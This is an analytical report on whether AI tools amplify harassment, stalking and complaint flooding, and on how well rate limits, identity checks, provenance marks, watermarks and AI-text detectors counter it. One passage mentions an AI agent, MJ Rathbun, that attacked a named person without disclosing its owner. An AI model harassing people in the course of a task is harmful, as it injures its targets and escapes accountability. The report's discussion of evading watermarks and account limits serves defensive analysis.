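The Revenge Porn Helpline, which helps British adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share, took 24,786 reports in 2025, an increase of 11.2%. But 20,396 of those were sessions with the helpline's own advice chatbot, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Direct contacts by phone or email rose by only 5.4%, to 4,390.

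The helpline also counts images, which is closer to what researchers need. It asked websites to remove 20,841 images for people who first made contact in 2025, 34.3% more than the year before. The number of images per direct contact therefore rose by about 27%. This might mean that offenders are posting more, but strangers copy images from site to site, and each copy may need its own removal request. Only 63 reports concerned synthetic sexual images, up from 58, so AI can't explain much of the increase unless many victims mistook fakes for real photographs. Mortimer thinks the true number of synthetic cases is much higher because victims often don't know the images exist.

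### Platforms, AI companies and incident databases

Social networks hold some of the best data on harassment, since they can count every post from every account, but their public reports mostly give totals. Meta, for example, estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. This measure counts views, so 5,000 abusive comments seen only by the victim and a few friends barely affect it, while one abusive post about a celebrity may add a million views. Platforms also publish how many posts they remove, but that depends on their rules and how hard they look. In January 2025 Meta stopped searching proactively for less serious violations, so its removals could fall even if users behaved no better. Totals for removed reviews also depend on rules and enforcement.

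AI companies can confirm that someone used AI, which the other organisations usually can't. But the main number they publish is also a total. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The next edition (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half, and Anthropic's July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the following six months.

This 16-fold rise in a year is almost no evidence about harassment. The page gives separate figures for only one type of abuse, child sexual exploitation. The bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, and the first edition's explanation mentioned neither. One person may have opened many of the accounts.

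Both companies describe selected cases in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can be a whole organisation, so this isn't a count of offenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and hacking, but not harassment. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". It would probably not include a man who uses a chatbot to write to his former wife every day.

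A different Anthropic study is a better template. It recorded what each of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI to do, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). For example, 67.3% had used it for tasks such as writing malware. A similar study of accounts banned for harassment could show how many messages each user generated and how many people those messages were about. It wouldn't show how many of the messages users sent, or how many they wrote by hand before using AI.

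Incident databases depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database covers the Dadig case in a single entry, *Incident 1506* (2026), with two reports attached, although he had eleven victims. Editors created the entry in May 2026, a year after the stalking began. Software then classified it as "overreliance and unsafe use" of AI, with the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. A researcher who searched only the malicious misuse category would miss the case, even though Dadig was convicted of stalking. The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* lists ten news articles about the same case, but that number reflects how newsworthy it was that a podcaster used a chatbot as a "therapist".

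### How much comes from a few people

Speeding up one harasser matters more if a few people produce most of the abuse. If harassers who are short of time produce a share s of all abuse, and AI multiplies their output by m, total abuse rises by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

For the 20-minute message in the earlier speed-up example, an LLM multiplied output by 5.6:

| Share of abuse from harassers who are short of time | Total abuse afterwards |
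|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times |
| 9% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 4.7 times |

In 2017, Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon published a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using software trained on human judgements to find them. In 2015, 34 users made almost 9% of the attacks, but about 80% came from more than 9,000 users who had each made fewer than five. Most of those people had presumably lost their temper in an argument, and a faster way to write would have made little difference to them.

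Attacks on Wikipedia may be unusually spread out across accounts because administrators block persistent attackers. The study also counted accounts rather than people, so one person with ten accounts could look like ten occasional offenders. Sharing of fake news on Twitter was far more concentrated. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 0.1% of a panel of American users posted about 80% of the links to fake news sources during the 2016 election. They suspected that some of those accounts were partly automated.

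Stalking also seems to be much more concentrated than attacks on Wikipedia. In the 2019 American survey, 18% of victims counted more than 50 incidents or said there were too many to count. If each of them had only 51 incidents, and every other victim had the midpoint of the range they chose, the 18% would account for about half of all incidents. At 100 each, they would account for about two-thirds.

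If AI multiplied the output of the stalkers in that last example by 5.6, the total number of incidents would roughly quadruple. The percentage of people who had been stalked wouldn't change, so the British survey could miss the increase completely. The true effect would be smaller, because the American figures include following people and waiting outside their homes, which an LLM can't do.

Repeat offenders are also one of five critical threat areas for British police, according to the *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026) from NCVPP, the national policing centre for these crimes. But the term covers both a man who assaults three partners in ten years and one who sends 3,000 emails in a month, and AI would mainly affect the second kind.

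### The case that time was never the main limit

Even if this arithmetic is right, the busiest harassers may not have been short of time, because obsessive people make time. The Toronto campaign ran to thousands of posts without an LLM, and Florence's alleged 687 posts would have fitted into a few hours a week. Matthew Hardy, whom a blog post from the charity The Cyber Helpline calls "Britain's Most Prolific Cyberstalker", went to prison in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out.

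Bans and lack of attention may have been tighter limits. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT for propaganda and to harass Chinese dissidents. They asked it for short comments in bulk, and one group asked for code to log in to several social networks automatically. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. X also appears to have suspended a linked set of accounts that had few or no followers. If organised operators with AI struggle to get strangers to read their posts, a lone harasser with a few new accounts probably will too.

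Sending more messages also creates more evidence. A police officer may be unsure what to make of two threatening emails, but 500 show a pattern, and each one is another chance for the sender to make a mistake that reveals who they are. A harasser who considers this has a reason to send fewer messages than AI allows.

The first of these arguments is the strongest, because most American victims counted ten incidents or fewer, and the highest daily rates in the court cases came from people working without AI. The argument about attention is convincing for public posts, but a message to a victim needs only one reader, and a council officer has to read even a dull complaint.

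Evidence is a weaker deterrent than it may seem, because many stalkers can send a great deal before anyone in authority looks at it. Police in England and Wales recorded 143,704 stalking offences in the year to March 2026, about one for every 13 people who said in the survey that they had been stalked. The survey and the police define stalking slightly differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

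### Newcomers and heavier complaints

The main reply to the sceptic is that AI also helps people who would once have given up. Someone angry enough to start a complaint may lose interest if it takes four hours to write, but finish it if it takes ten minutes. These people add to the number of harassers and may even lower the average output per harasser, as in the example of the 50 newcomers.

Hacking offers some support for this. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes individuals who attacked many victims in ways that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. OpenAI's October 2025 report makes a more limited claim, that attackers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks to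 move faster". But hackers gain more from AI than most harassers do, because breaking into a company takes far more skill than insulting someone.

American court data come closest to a per-person measurement. Shah and Levy found that new litigants accounted for most of the surge, while existing litigants each filed only slightly more cases. This supports the sceptic's argument about existing filers, but supports the reply about newcomers. However, most of the newcomers weren't harassing anyone, and people with a legal claim may respond to AI differently from people with an obsession.

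New offenders should raise the number of victims in the stalking figures. The British survey showed no such rise in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The higher percentage for 2026 could be a delayed effect, perhaps because more people now use AI, but it could equally be due to the changes to the questionnaire.

There is much better evidence for the other part of the reply, that AI makes each item take longer to handle. Schmitz and colleagues found more cases of longer or more complex requests than of extra requests, and one English school trust had more work without more complaints. If an office gets 100 complaints a year and each takes three hours instead of two, its workload rises by half even though nobody has complained more often. A persistent complainant could therefore burden an institution much more without sending anything extra, and a count of items per offender would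 not show the increase.

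## Rate limits, fees and identity checks

A platform or public body can restrict how much people send without having to prove that AI wrote it. The most common method is a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an account, person or address may take in a given time. In the earlier formula for daily output, once software does the writing and sending, a harasser's output depends on the number of accounts and the cap on each.

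### The token bucket

The simplest rate limit is a fixed number a day, such as 20 posts, but someone can post 20 times just before midnight and 20 more just after. A common algorithm called the token bucket avoids this. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens, and the software adds new ones steadily at a rate of r a day. Every post uses one token. When the bucket is full, new tokens are discarded, and when it is empty, the account has to wait. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, lists three ways to treat an item that arrives too early: delay it, discard it, or mark it for lower priority.

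In t days, an account can take at most

b + rt

actions, because it starts with no more than b tokens, gains no more than rt, and spends one each time. If b is 10 and r is 20, a new token arrives every 72 minutes and the account can post up to 150 times in a week. Staying quiet for a month doesn't help, since the bucket still holds only 10 tokens. A monthly quota of 600 would let the same person send all 600 in one night.

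The token bucket does little to stop a patient harasser. In two years, this account could make 14,610 posts, more than the entire Toronto campaign. Many ordinary people post as often as the campaign's author did, so a platform can't set the cap much lower without annoying them.

### The price of another account

Anyone in a hurry can open more accounts. With m accounts, the maximum is m(b + rt), so a harasser who wants N posts in t days needs about N/(b + rt) accounts. If each account costs c, the total cost is

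cN / (b + rt)

Posting the Toronto campaign's 12,000 items in a week would take 80 accounts. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells access to numbers for this purpose. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced an index of prices for this access, covering more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, and the table applies three of them to the Toronto example. The last column assumes that the platform spots each account and closes it after five posts.

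| Price of one verification | 80 accounts | 2,400 accounts, closed after five posts each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (average for X and Instagram) | $8 | $240 |
| $1.02 (average for WhatsApp) | $82 | $2,448 |
| $4.93 (average across platforms in Japan) | $394 | $11,832 |

The $8 for accounts is more than 30 times the 24 cents it costs to write the posts with a cheap model, but it won't stop anyone. Tightening the cap hardly helps. If the platform halved every account's posting allowance, the harasser would need 160 accounts and pay another $8, while honest users could post only half as much. Closing the harasser's accounts after five posts each would add $232 without affecting honest users, provided the platform closes the right accounts.

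These prices cover only the phone check, not the harasser's time. A new account also has no history, so some sites give its reviews little weight. Some purchases also fail. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller but over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay for failures at the first seller would spend nearly five times the listed price per working account.

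### Limits on what a target receives

The limits so far apply to the sender, but a platform can also limit how many messages each person receives from strangers. It gives the recipient a token bucket that all unknown senders share, and each message uses one token. If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at R a day, the recipient gets at most B + Rt messages from strangers in t days, however many accounts send them. Someone with 80 accounts and a sender limit of 20 a day can send 1,600 messages a day, but with a receiver limit of 10 a day, only about 10 of them get through.

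But honest strangers have to share those 10 places with the harasser. If five of them write to the target each day, and the platform picks at random from everything that arrives, she would see one of their messages about once a month. The harasser can no longer overwhelm her with messages, but he can still cut her off from new customers, journalists or readers. A platform can reduce the damage by choosing first from older accounts or from friends of friends.

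A receiver limit also fails when a harasser contacts many people once each. Someone who sends a different accusation to each of a victim's 150 colleagues and relatives would not reach any recipient's limit. A sender limit of 20 messages a day would make the same mailing take eight days. The two limits therefore cover different attacks, and neither removes posts or reviews about the victim that strangers read elsewhere.

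Several large platforms offer some form of receiver limits. In 2021 Instagram introduced a setting called Limits, which temporarily hides comments and message requests from people who don't follow the user or who started following them only recently. Since 2023 it has let users send only one text message to a person who doesn't follow them until that person accepts the request. X lets the author of a post choose who can reply. Google's pause on new reviews after a spike, described earlier, works the same way for a business.

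Evidence that these tools reduce harassment is scarce. The best-known result for any such restriction comes from WhatsApp, which in April 2020 stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already passed through a long chain of people. Within weeks, the company reported a 70% fall in such messages. This suggests that a small obstacle can have a large effect on people who forward things casually. A harasser is more determined, and could avoid a forwarding limit by using an LLM to write a new message for each recipient.

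### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one person controls many accounts that appear to belong to different people. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. A platform can be that authority, but it usually knows very little about its users. It can make each extra account more expensive or look for signs that several accounts belong to the same person.

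Phone checks make accounts more expensive, but how much depends heavily on national rules. The University of Cambridge attributes high prices in Japan and Australia ($3.24) to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Average prices were $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market.

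One country's law may do little for victims who live there, because a harasser on Facebook or Instagram can post about anyone using an account from whichever country is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so a message from an unfamiliar country code may put the recipient on guard. Account prices on those two apps were among the highest, and they rose 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram before national elections, when demand for local numbers probably increases.

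Device checks link accounts by comparing the phone or browser and the internet address that each one uses, so a platform can close 80 accounts together if they all lead to one laptop. The last column of the table assumes this kind of detection. Device checks can also shut out bystanders, because people in a library, a hostel or a women's refuge share computers and addresses. Blocking the university library where an investigator watched Atas type would also have cut off its students.

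CAPTCHAs are tests meant to tell people from software, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Schmitz and colleagues note that these tests are no longer reliable. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, July 2026) concludes that modern bot defences face an inherent conflict, because the signs of trust that ordinary people can easily supply are also available to abusers. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would miss most AI-assisted complaints, because people still submit them by hand.

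### Digital identity and personhood credentials

A stronger check ties each account to a real person. With a national digital identity, a user logs in through a system that has already confirmed who they are. According to Schmitz and colleagues, more than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, though the quality varies greatly. A public body that uses one can automatically enforce a limit per person and fill in details it already holds, which saves honest applicants some work.

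Identity checks work best where people must give their real name anyway, as in a benefits claim. On a discussion site, they would end anonymity. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere proposed a compromise called a personhood credential, which proves that someone is a real and distinct person without revealing who they are.

The issuer checks a person once, perhaps in an office, and gives them a digital secret. When the person joins a website, their phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code. The code is always the same on that site, so the person can't open a second account with the same credential. The code is different on every other site, so two sites can't compare records to track someone. A cryptographic proof shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing whose it is. If everyone had only one credential, m would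 be 1 and the price of an extra account would no longer matter.

In practice, m may be slightly higher, because people can lend, sell or lose control of a credential, and one person may qualify for credentials from several issuers. A harasser with his own credential and three borrowed ones could still post 12,000 items in about five months under the limit above. A credential also shows only that a person is responsible for an account, and that person can leave an AI agent to run it unattended.

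Issuing credentials has its own problems. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to stop them from signing up twice, and regulators in Spain and Kenya have at times ordered it to stop collecting scans. An issuer that relied on passports would exclude people without one.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. According to official figures, this reduced malicious comments by about one percentage point, so many people are evidently willing to be abusive under a verified name. The figures counted comments rather than people, so they can't show whether the few who ran many accounts had to stop. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from a company that ran two of the country's biggest sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

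### Fees, forms and blocked addresses

Public bodies have cruder tools than platforms, and they can introduce some of them within days. In the 84 cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, governments made requests harder or more expensive to submit in 14 (17%), began using AI tools themselves in 21 (25%), and made small changes to the service in 13 (15%). South Korea's electronic courts, for instance, added a way to check whether a case number is genuine.

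Friction can take many forms. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. A Dutch reform stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, without changing individuals' rights. A body can also cap the number of claims from each person, or close its online form and require people to submit claims in person. Schmitz and colleagues think friction would probably contain most floods of submissions, as it has in the past, but they warn that it may not deter people who set out to cause harm.

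A lone harasser is such a person. Suppose the office in the earlier example, which normally receives 90 complaints a week and gets another 50 from one harasser, introduces a $10 fee, and one honest complainant in ten gives up. The office would lose nine genuine complaints a week, and the harasser would have to pay $500 a week to keep sending 50. That would stop many people, but not a wealthy one. If the office waived the fee for people who can't afford it, it would also have to waive it for a harasser like Atas, who was insolvent.

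A better design might charge only for repeated complaints. If the first two complaints in a year were free and each later one cost $20, a parent with one grievance would pay nothing and someone who sent 100 would owe $1,960. The office would need an identity check to know that all 100 came from one person. The scheme would also penalise a tenant whose landlord breaks the rules every month, unless the office refunded the fee for complaints it upheld.

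Governments can also make a successful claim worth less, for example by narrowing who qualifies for a payment. This might discourage someone who files a dubious claim for money, but it won't deter a complainant who doesn't expect to win and wants an official to spend a week answering accusations.

### One very long complaint

A rate limit restricts how many items a person can send, so a 58-page letter to a school counts as one. Schmitz and colleagues say rate limits are unlikely to help with longer or more complex requests, which were the most common problem in their cases. Suppose an office allows each person two complaints a month and takes three minutes to read a page. A person who stays within the limit could take up 24 minutes with two four-page complaints, or almost six hours with two 58-page ones.

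Network engineers often set a token bucket to count bytes rather than packets, so a large packet uses up more of the allowance. The equivalent for complaints is a limit on words or pages. Such a limit used to be hard on honest complainants who write badly, because cutting a long story down to four pages takes skill, but an LLM can now do that in seconds. Some will still have a case too complicated to fit, and a harasser may move the excess pages into attachments.

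Standard forms also help staff recognise repeat complaints. If a form asks for the date, the decision and the remedy wanted, staff can compare the answers with the complainant's previous ones and see that a sixth complaint repeats the fifth, even if the wording is different. But someone whose problem matches none of the boxes may choose the wrong one or give up.

Neither tool works on a request that is short but takes days to answer. English law lets a council refuse a freedom of information request if finding the material would take more than 18 hours. The council can also add up the time for similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from one person, or from several people who seem to be acting together. Splitting one request among ten invented names shouldn't defeat this receiver limit if staff notice the resemblance. The 18 hours don't include time spent blacking out other people's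 details, which can be the slowest part.

Recipients can also use AI tools to reduce how much they have to read. British councils have used them to analyse large numbers of comments on planning policies, and Brazilian officials have used them to spot fake medical certificates. According to Schmitz and colleagues, nearly all of these tools handle just one step of a process. In many countries the law restricts automated decisions, so an official still has to check an AI summary before rejecting a complaint based on it.

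### Two papers a month

One of the clearest recent tests of a cap is at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, with volunteer moderators checking what comes in. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap".

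Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was about 2.8%.

The cap may have had some effect even though it appears to have failed. A limit of two affects only people who would have sent three or more papers. If, hypothetically, 300 authors had each been sending five papers a month, the cap would remove 900 papers, about 2% of September's total, and less than one month of normal growth would replace them. One month's figures also can't show how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

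Total submissions may be the wrong measure of whether the cap works. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which delays everyone else. If those authors now send two papers each, the cap has partly worked, even in a month with record submissions. Figures for the heaviest submitters before and after October would show whether this has happened. A cap on harassment could likewise protect one victim from a very active harasser while total abuse across the platform kept rising.

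arXiv has an advantage that most social networks lack, because its authors want credit under their own names. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established one, according to Gault. Even so, the cap has an obvious gap. It applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all of its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns. That is a legitimate version of using several accounts. A harasser with no reputation to protect could do the same with invented people.

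Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have. Researchers who use AI well may have three good papers in a month, and rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. A resident with three real problems could make the same objection to a complaints office that set its cap by staff numbers.

### Who loses from friction

Schmitz and colleagues point out that friction especially deters vulnerable users, including poorer people and those less comfortable online. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications for this reason. A visual CAPTCHA shuts out blind people unless the site offers an alternative, and a housebound person may be unable to attend an appointment in person. Many of these people have more reason than most to deal with public bodies, and some have only recently found complaining manageable because a chatbot helps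 with the writing.

Identity checks put other people at risk. A woman hiding from a former partner may need an account that nobody can connect to her name. If she has to verify it by phone and he pays for her phone contract, he may find out about the account. A platform that collects identity documents also has to keep them safe. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A harasser who obtained those photographs could identify users without the deanonymization methods described earlier.

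Personhood credentials would hide her name from the website, but limiting each person to one account would make false reports more harmful. Someone whose account a platform closes by mistake can usually open another. Under a one-account limit, a false report that got her account closed would shut her out for good unless the platform offered a working appeal. An abusive partner could also take her credential or force her to use it for him.

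## Provenance and detection

Rate limits, fees and identity checks restrict honest people along with harassers. A more selective approach is to identify content that comes from a harasser and act only on that. Provenance, information attached to content or an account that shows who or what produced it, could help if AI companies attached it and nobody removed it. Where it is missing, a platform has to infer the source from the content or from how the account behaves.

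### Signed records in images and video

The main standard for attaching provenance information to files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard makes a file, it adds a record of the tool, the time and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can open the file in a free viewer, which recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers.

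A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file or its record since the tool signed them. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so a missing one doesn't show whether a photograph is genuine.

Records also disappear easily. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many websites discard the record when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about where the video came from, and it did so in the description. A victim who wants to keep a fake image as evidence is therefore better off saving the original file as well as a screenshot.

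### Watermarks in images and text

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive changes that destroy a signed record. Google's SynthID alters an image's pixels in a pattern that Google's software can detect but people can't see. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners in its transparency work. These watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but not every attack. Researchers at the University of Waterloo showed in 2025 that people could often use software to remove image watermarks without knowing how a company had made them.

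Text has no pixels, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple method. Before the LLM picks each token, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but somebody with the key can count the favoured tokens. About half the tokens in a human-written text should be favoured by chance, so a text of T tokens with g favoured ones gets the score

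z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

and the higher the score, the less likely it is that a person happened to choose those words.

Suppose the nudging raises the favoured share to 70%. A 200-token message then has 140 favoured tokens and a score of 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million human-written texts would score that high. A 40-token post, the length in Musser's cost model, has 28 favoured tokens and a score of 2.5. About one in 120 human-written posts would score that high, so a platform with a million human-written posts a day would get more than 8,000 false alarms daily.

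This is presumably why the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content exempts short text from watermarking. The limit is 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Most insults and many abusive reviews are shorter than that, while a formal complaint is much longer.

Even a long complaint may lose its watermark if it is edited or translated, because this replaces many of its tokens and brings the share of favoured tokens back towards half. The recipient may also have no way to check for a watermark. According to *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a note by the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is less reliable. A headteacher who received a 58-page letter would therefore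 have to find a specialist to check it.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Under a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth, the company running an AI agent signs each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests in a similar way since 2025. The signature identifies the company, which could then look up the customer who gave the agent its task.

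But an agent on a harasser's own computer can use an ordinary browser and send no signature. Websites can't reject every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Signatures therefore help a website recognise well-behaved agents, but don't help it tell other agents from people.

EU guidance goes further than naming the company. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets the AI Act as requiring agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its example is an email from an agent with an AI label at the top, and it suggests that agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would have met only the first requirement, since it presented itself as an AI but named no owner.

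The guidelines are not binding, and the duty to disclose falls on whoever supplies the agent. It covers only direct interaction between software and a person. If a human forwards text that an AI wrote, the exchange counts as indirect and requires no disclosure. The duty therefore does not cover most of the flooding that Schmitz and colleagues documented.

### Labelling duties in the EU and California

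The EU and California both began to require marks on AI-generated content on 2 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a bill, SB 1000, widened California's law on 30 September, with immediate effect. The table combines that change with the platform rules in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025).

| | EU | California |
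|---|---|---|
| What AI companies must mark | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Which AI systems | Those offered in the EU, or whose output people use there | Any that the public in California can use (before SB 1000, only those with over a million monthly users) |
| Extra time | Marking by 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | None for AI companies after August |
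| Next date | 2 February 2027: one company's detection system should work with another's watermarks | 1 January 2027: large platforms must show users any provenance data and not knowingly remove it |

Dropping the million-user threshold matters for harassment because it extends the requirements to small "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photos. Their developers may not bother to comply, though. The 2025 text lets only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, sue for the penalty of $5,000 per violation, so a victim can't use it to sue the developer herself.

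The platform rules should reduce the losses the Washington Post found. They apply to social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They do not cover an image emailed to the victim's employer.

California's law also requires AI companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a piece of content. In mid-August, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that tools were missing. In Europe, 266 organisations had signed the code of practice by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, whose chatbot Grok features in several of the cases described earlier. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

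### Why a label doesn't lead to the harasser

The EU also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them visibly. A lone harasser will usually be exempt, because the AI Act leaves out individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's guidelines give deepfakes that individuals post on social media as an example of exempt use. Someone who regularly makes money from them loses the exemption. Even when a harasser is exempt, other laws may forbid the image, and the AI company must still add its hidden mark.

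That mark identifies the software but not its user. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the August version of the law requires a hidden mark to include, where feasible, the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The checking tool must withhold personal provenance data, which includes anything that could reasonably connect the content to a particular user. PLMJ reports a similar limit in the EU code, which recommends extra metadata only if it contains no personal data.

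*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says that people will be able to find out where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it". The claim about creators seems right only for people who choose to be named. The 2025 text excludes information in a digital signature from personal provenance data, so a photographer can sign a picture and get credit for it, but a stalker won't sign.

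Legislators had good reason to leave names out. If every AI-edited picture identified its maker, a woman who posted one from an anonymous account could reveal herself to a man she was hiding from. The unique identifier is a compromise, because a company that kept suitable records could match it to an account under a court order. A victim who runs the check herself learns only that the picture of her is fake. She already knows that, but the result may help her convince an employer or relative who believes the picture.

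Open-weight models weaken even this, because someone who runs a downloaded copy decides whether the software adds a mark. Under the Commission's guidelines, complete open-source AI systems have to comply with the marking rules, but suppliers of a bare model don't, although the Commission encourages them to build marking in. In California, from January 2027 under the 2025 text, websites that offer AI systems or model weights for download may not knowingly provide a system that adds no mark. This could make unmarked image generators harder to find, but it won't remove the copies people already have, and it doesn't cover marks in text.

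### How accurate AI-text detectors are

Detectors of AI-written text don't need a watermark, so they can also catch text from open-weight models. Most are classifiers trained on human-written and AI-written passages to tell the two apart. The detector scores each new text, and the user sets the threshold for calling it AI-written. A stricter threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text.

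AI-text detectors have a poor reputation, which was justified for older ones. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. An office that used such a detector on complaints would have discriminated against immigrants.

Recent independent tests are more favourable, at least for the best products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages that included reviews, news articles and CVs. The commercial products did better, and one, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI text or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words. Only Pangram could keep false accusations to 0.5% of human-written texts without missing much more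 AI text. In a research competition the same year, several teams caught over 99% of AI-written passages while wrongly flagging 5% of human-written ones.

The most relevant result from 2026 comes from Shah and Levy's study of American courts, in which an AI-text detector wrongly flagged one of 800 old complaints. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, although with only one error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. The study can't show how much AI text the detector missed, because nobody knows which of the newer complaints AI wrote.

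Some people are also good at detecting AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to five people who often use LLMs for writing, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one article. An experienced complaints officer may therefore recognise AI writing more reliably than the ordinary readers in the earlier experiments, who did about as well as chance when judging reviews. However, the articles were longer than most reviews, and five people are a small group.

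Most of these tests sort texts into human-written and AI-written, but many real complaints are a mixture. If a tenant writes two angry pages and asks a chatbot to make them polite, neither label is clearly right.

### Fifty complaints among ten thousand

Even an accurate detector's flags can be mostly wrong when what it looks for is rare. Suppose an ombudsman gets 10,000 complaints, and 50 come from one person flooding the office with AI-written text. Assume for now that everyone else writes by hand. A detector that catches 95% of AI-written complaints and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 47 of the flooder's complaints and about 100 from other people. The table adds the false alarm rates from the competition and from the court complaints.

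| Honest complaints wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 498 | 9% |
| 1% | 47 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.125% | 47 | 12 | 79% |

With the best of these detectors, the problem looks nearly solved. At ten minutes per item, staff would need about ten hours to check everything flagged, compared with almost 1,700 hours to check every item.

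But honest complainants use AI too. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of recent court complaints. If the same share of honest complainants use AI, a perfect detector flags all 50 of the flooder's complaints and 1,791 others, so only 2.7% of its flags lead to the flooder. If half of them use AI, the figure is 1%. Even a perfect detector is then far worse at singling out the flooder than the 1% detector was when everyone else wrote by hand.

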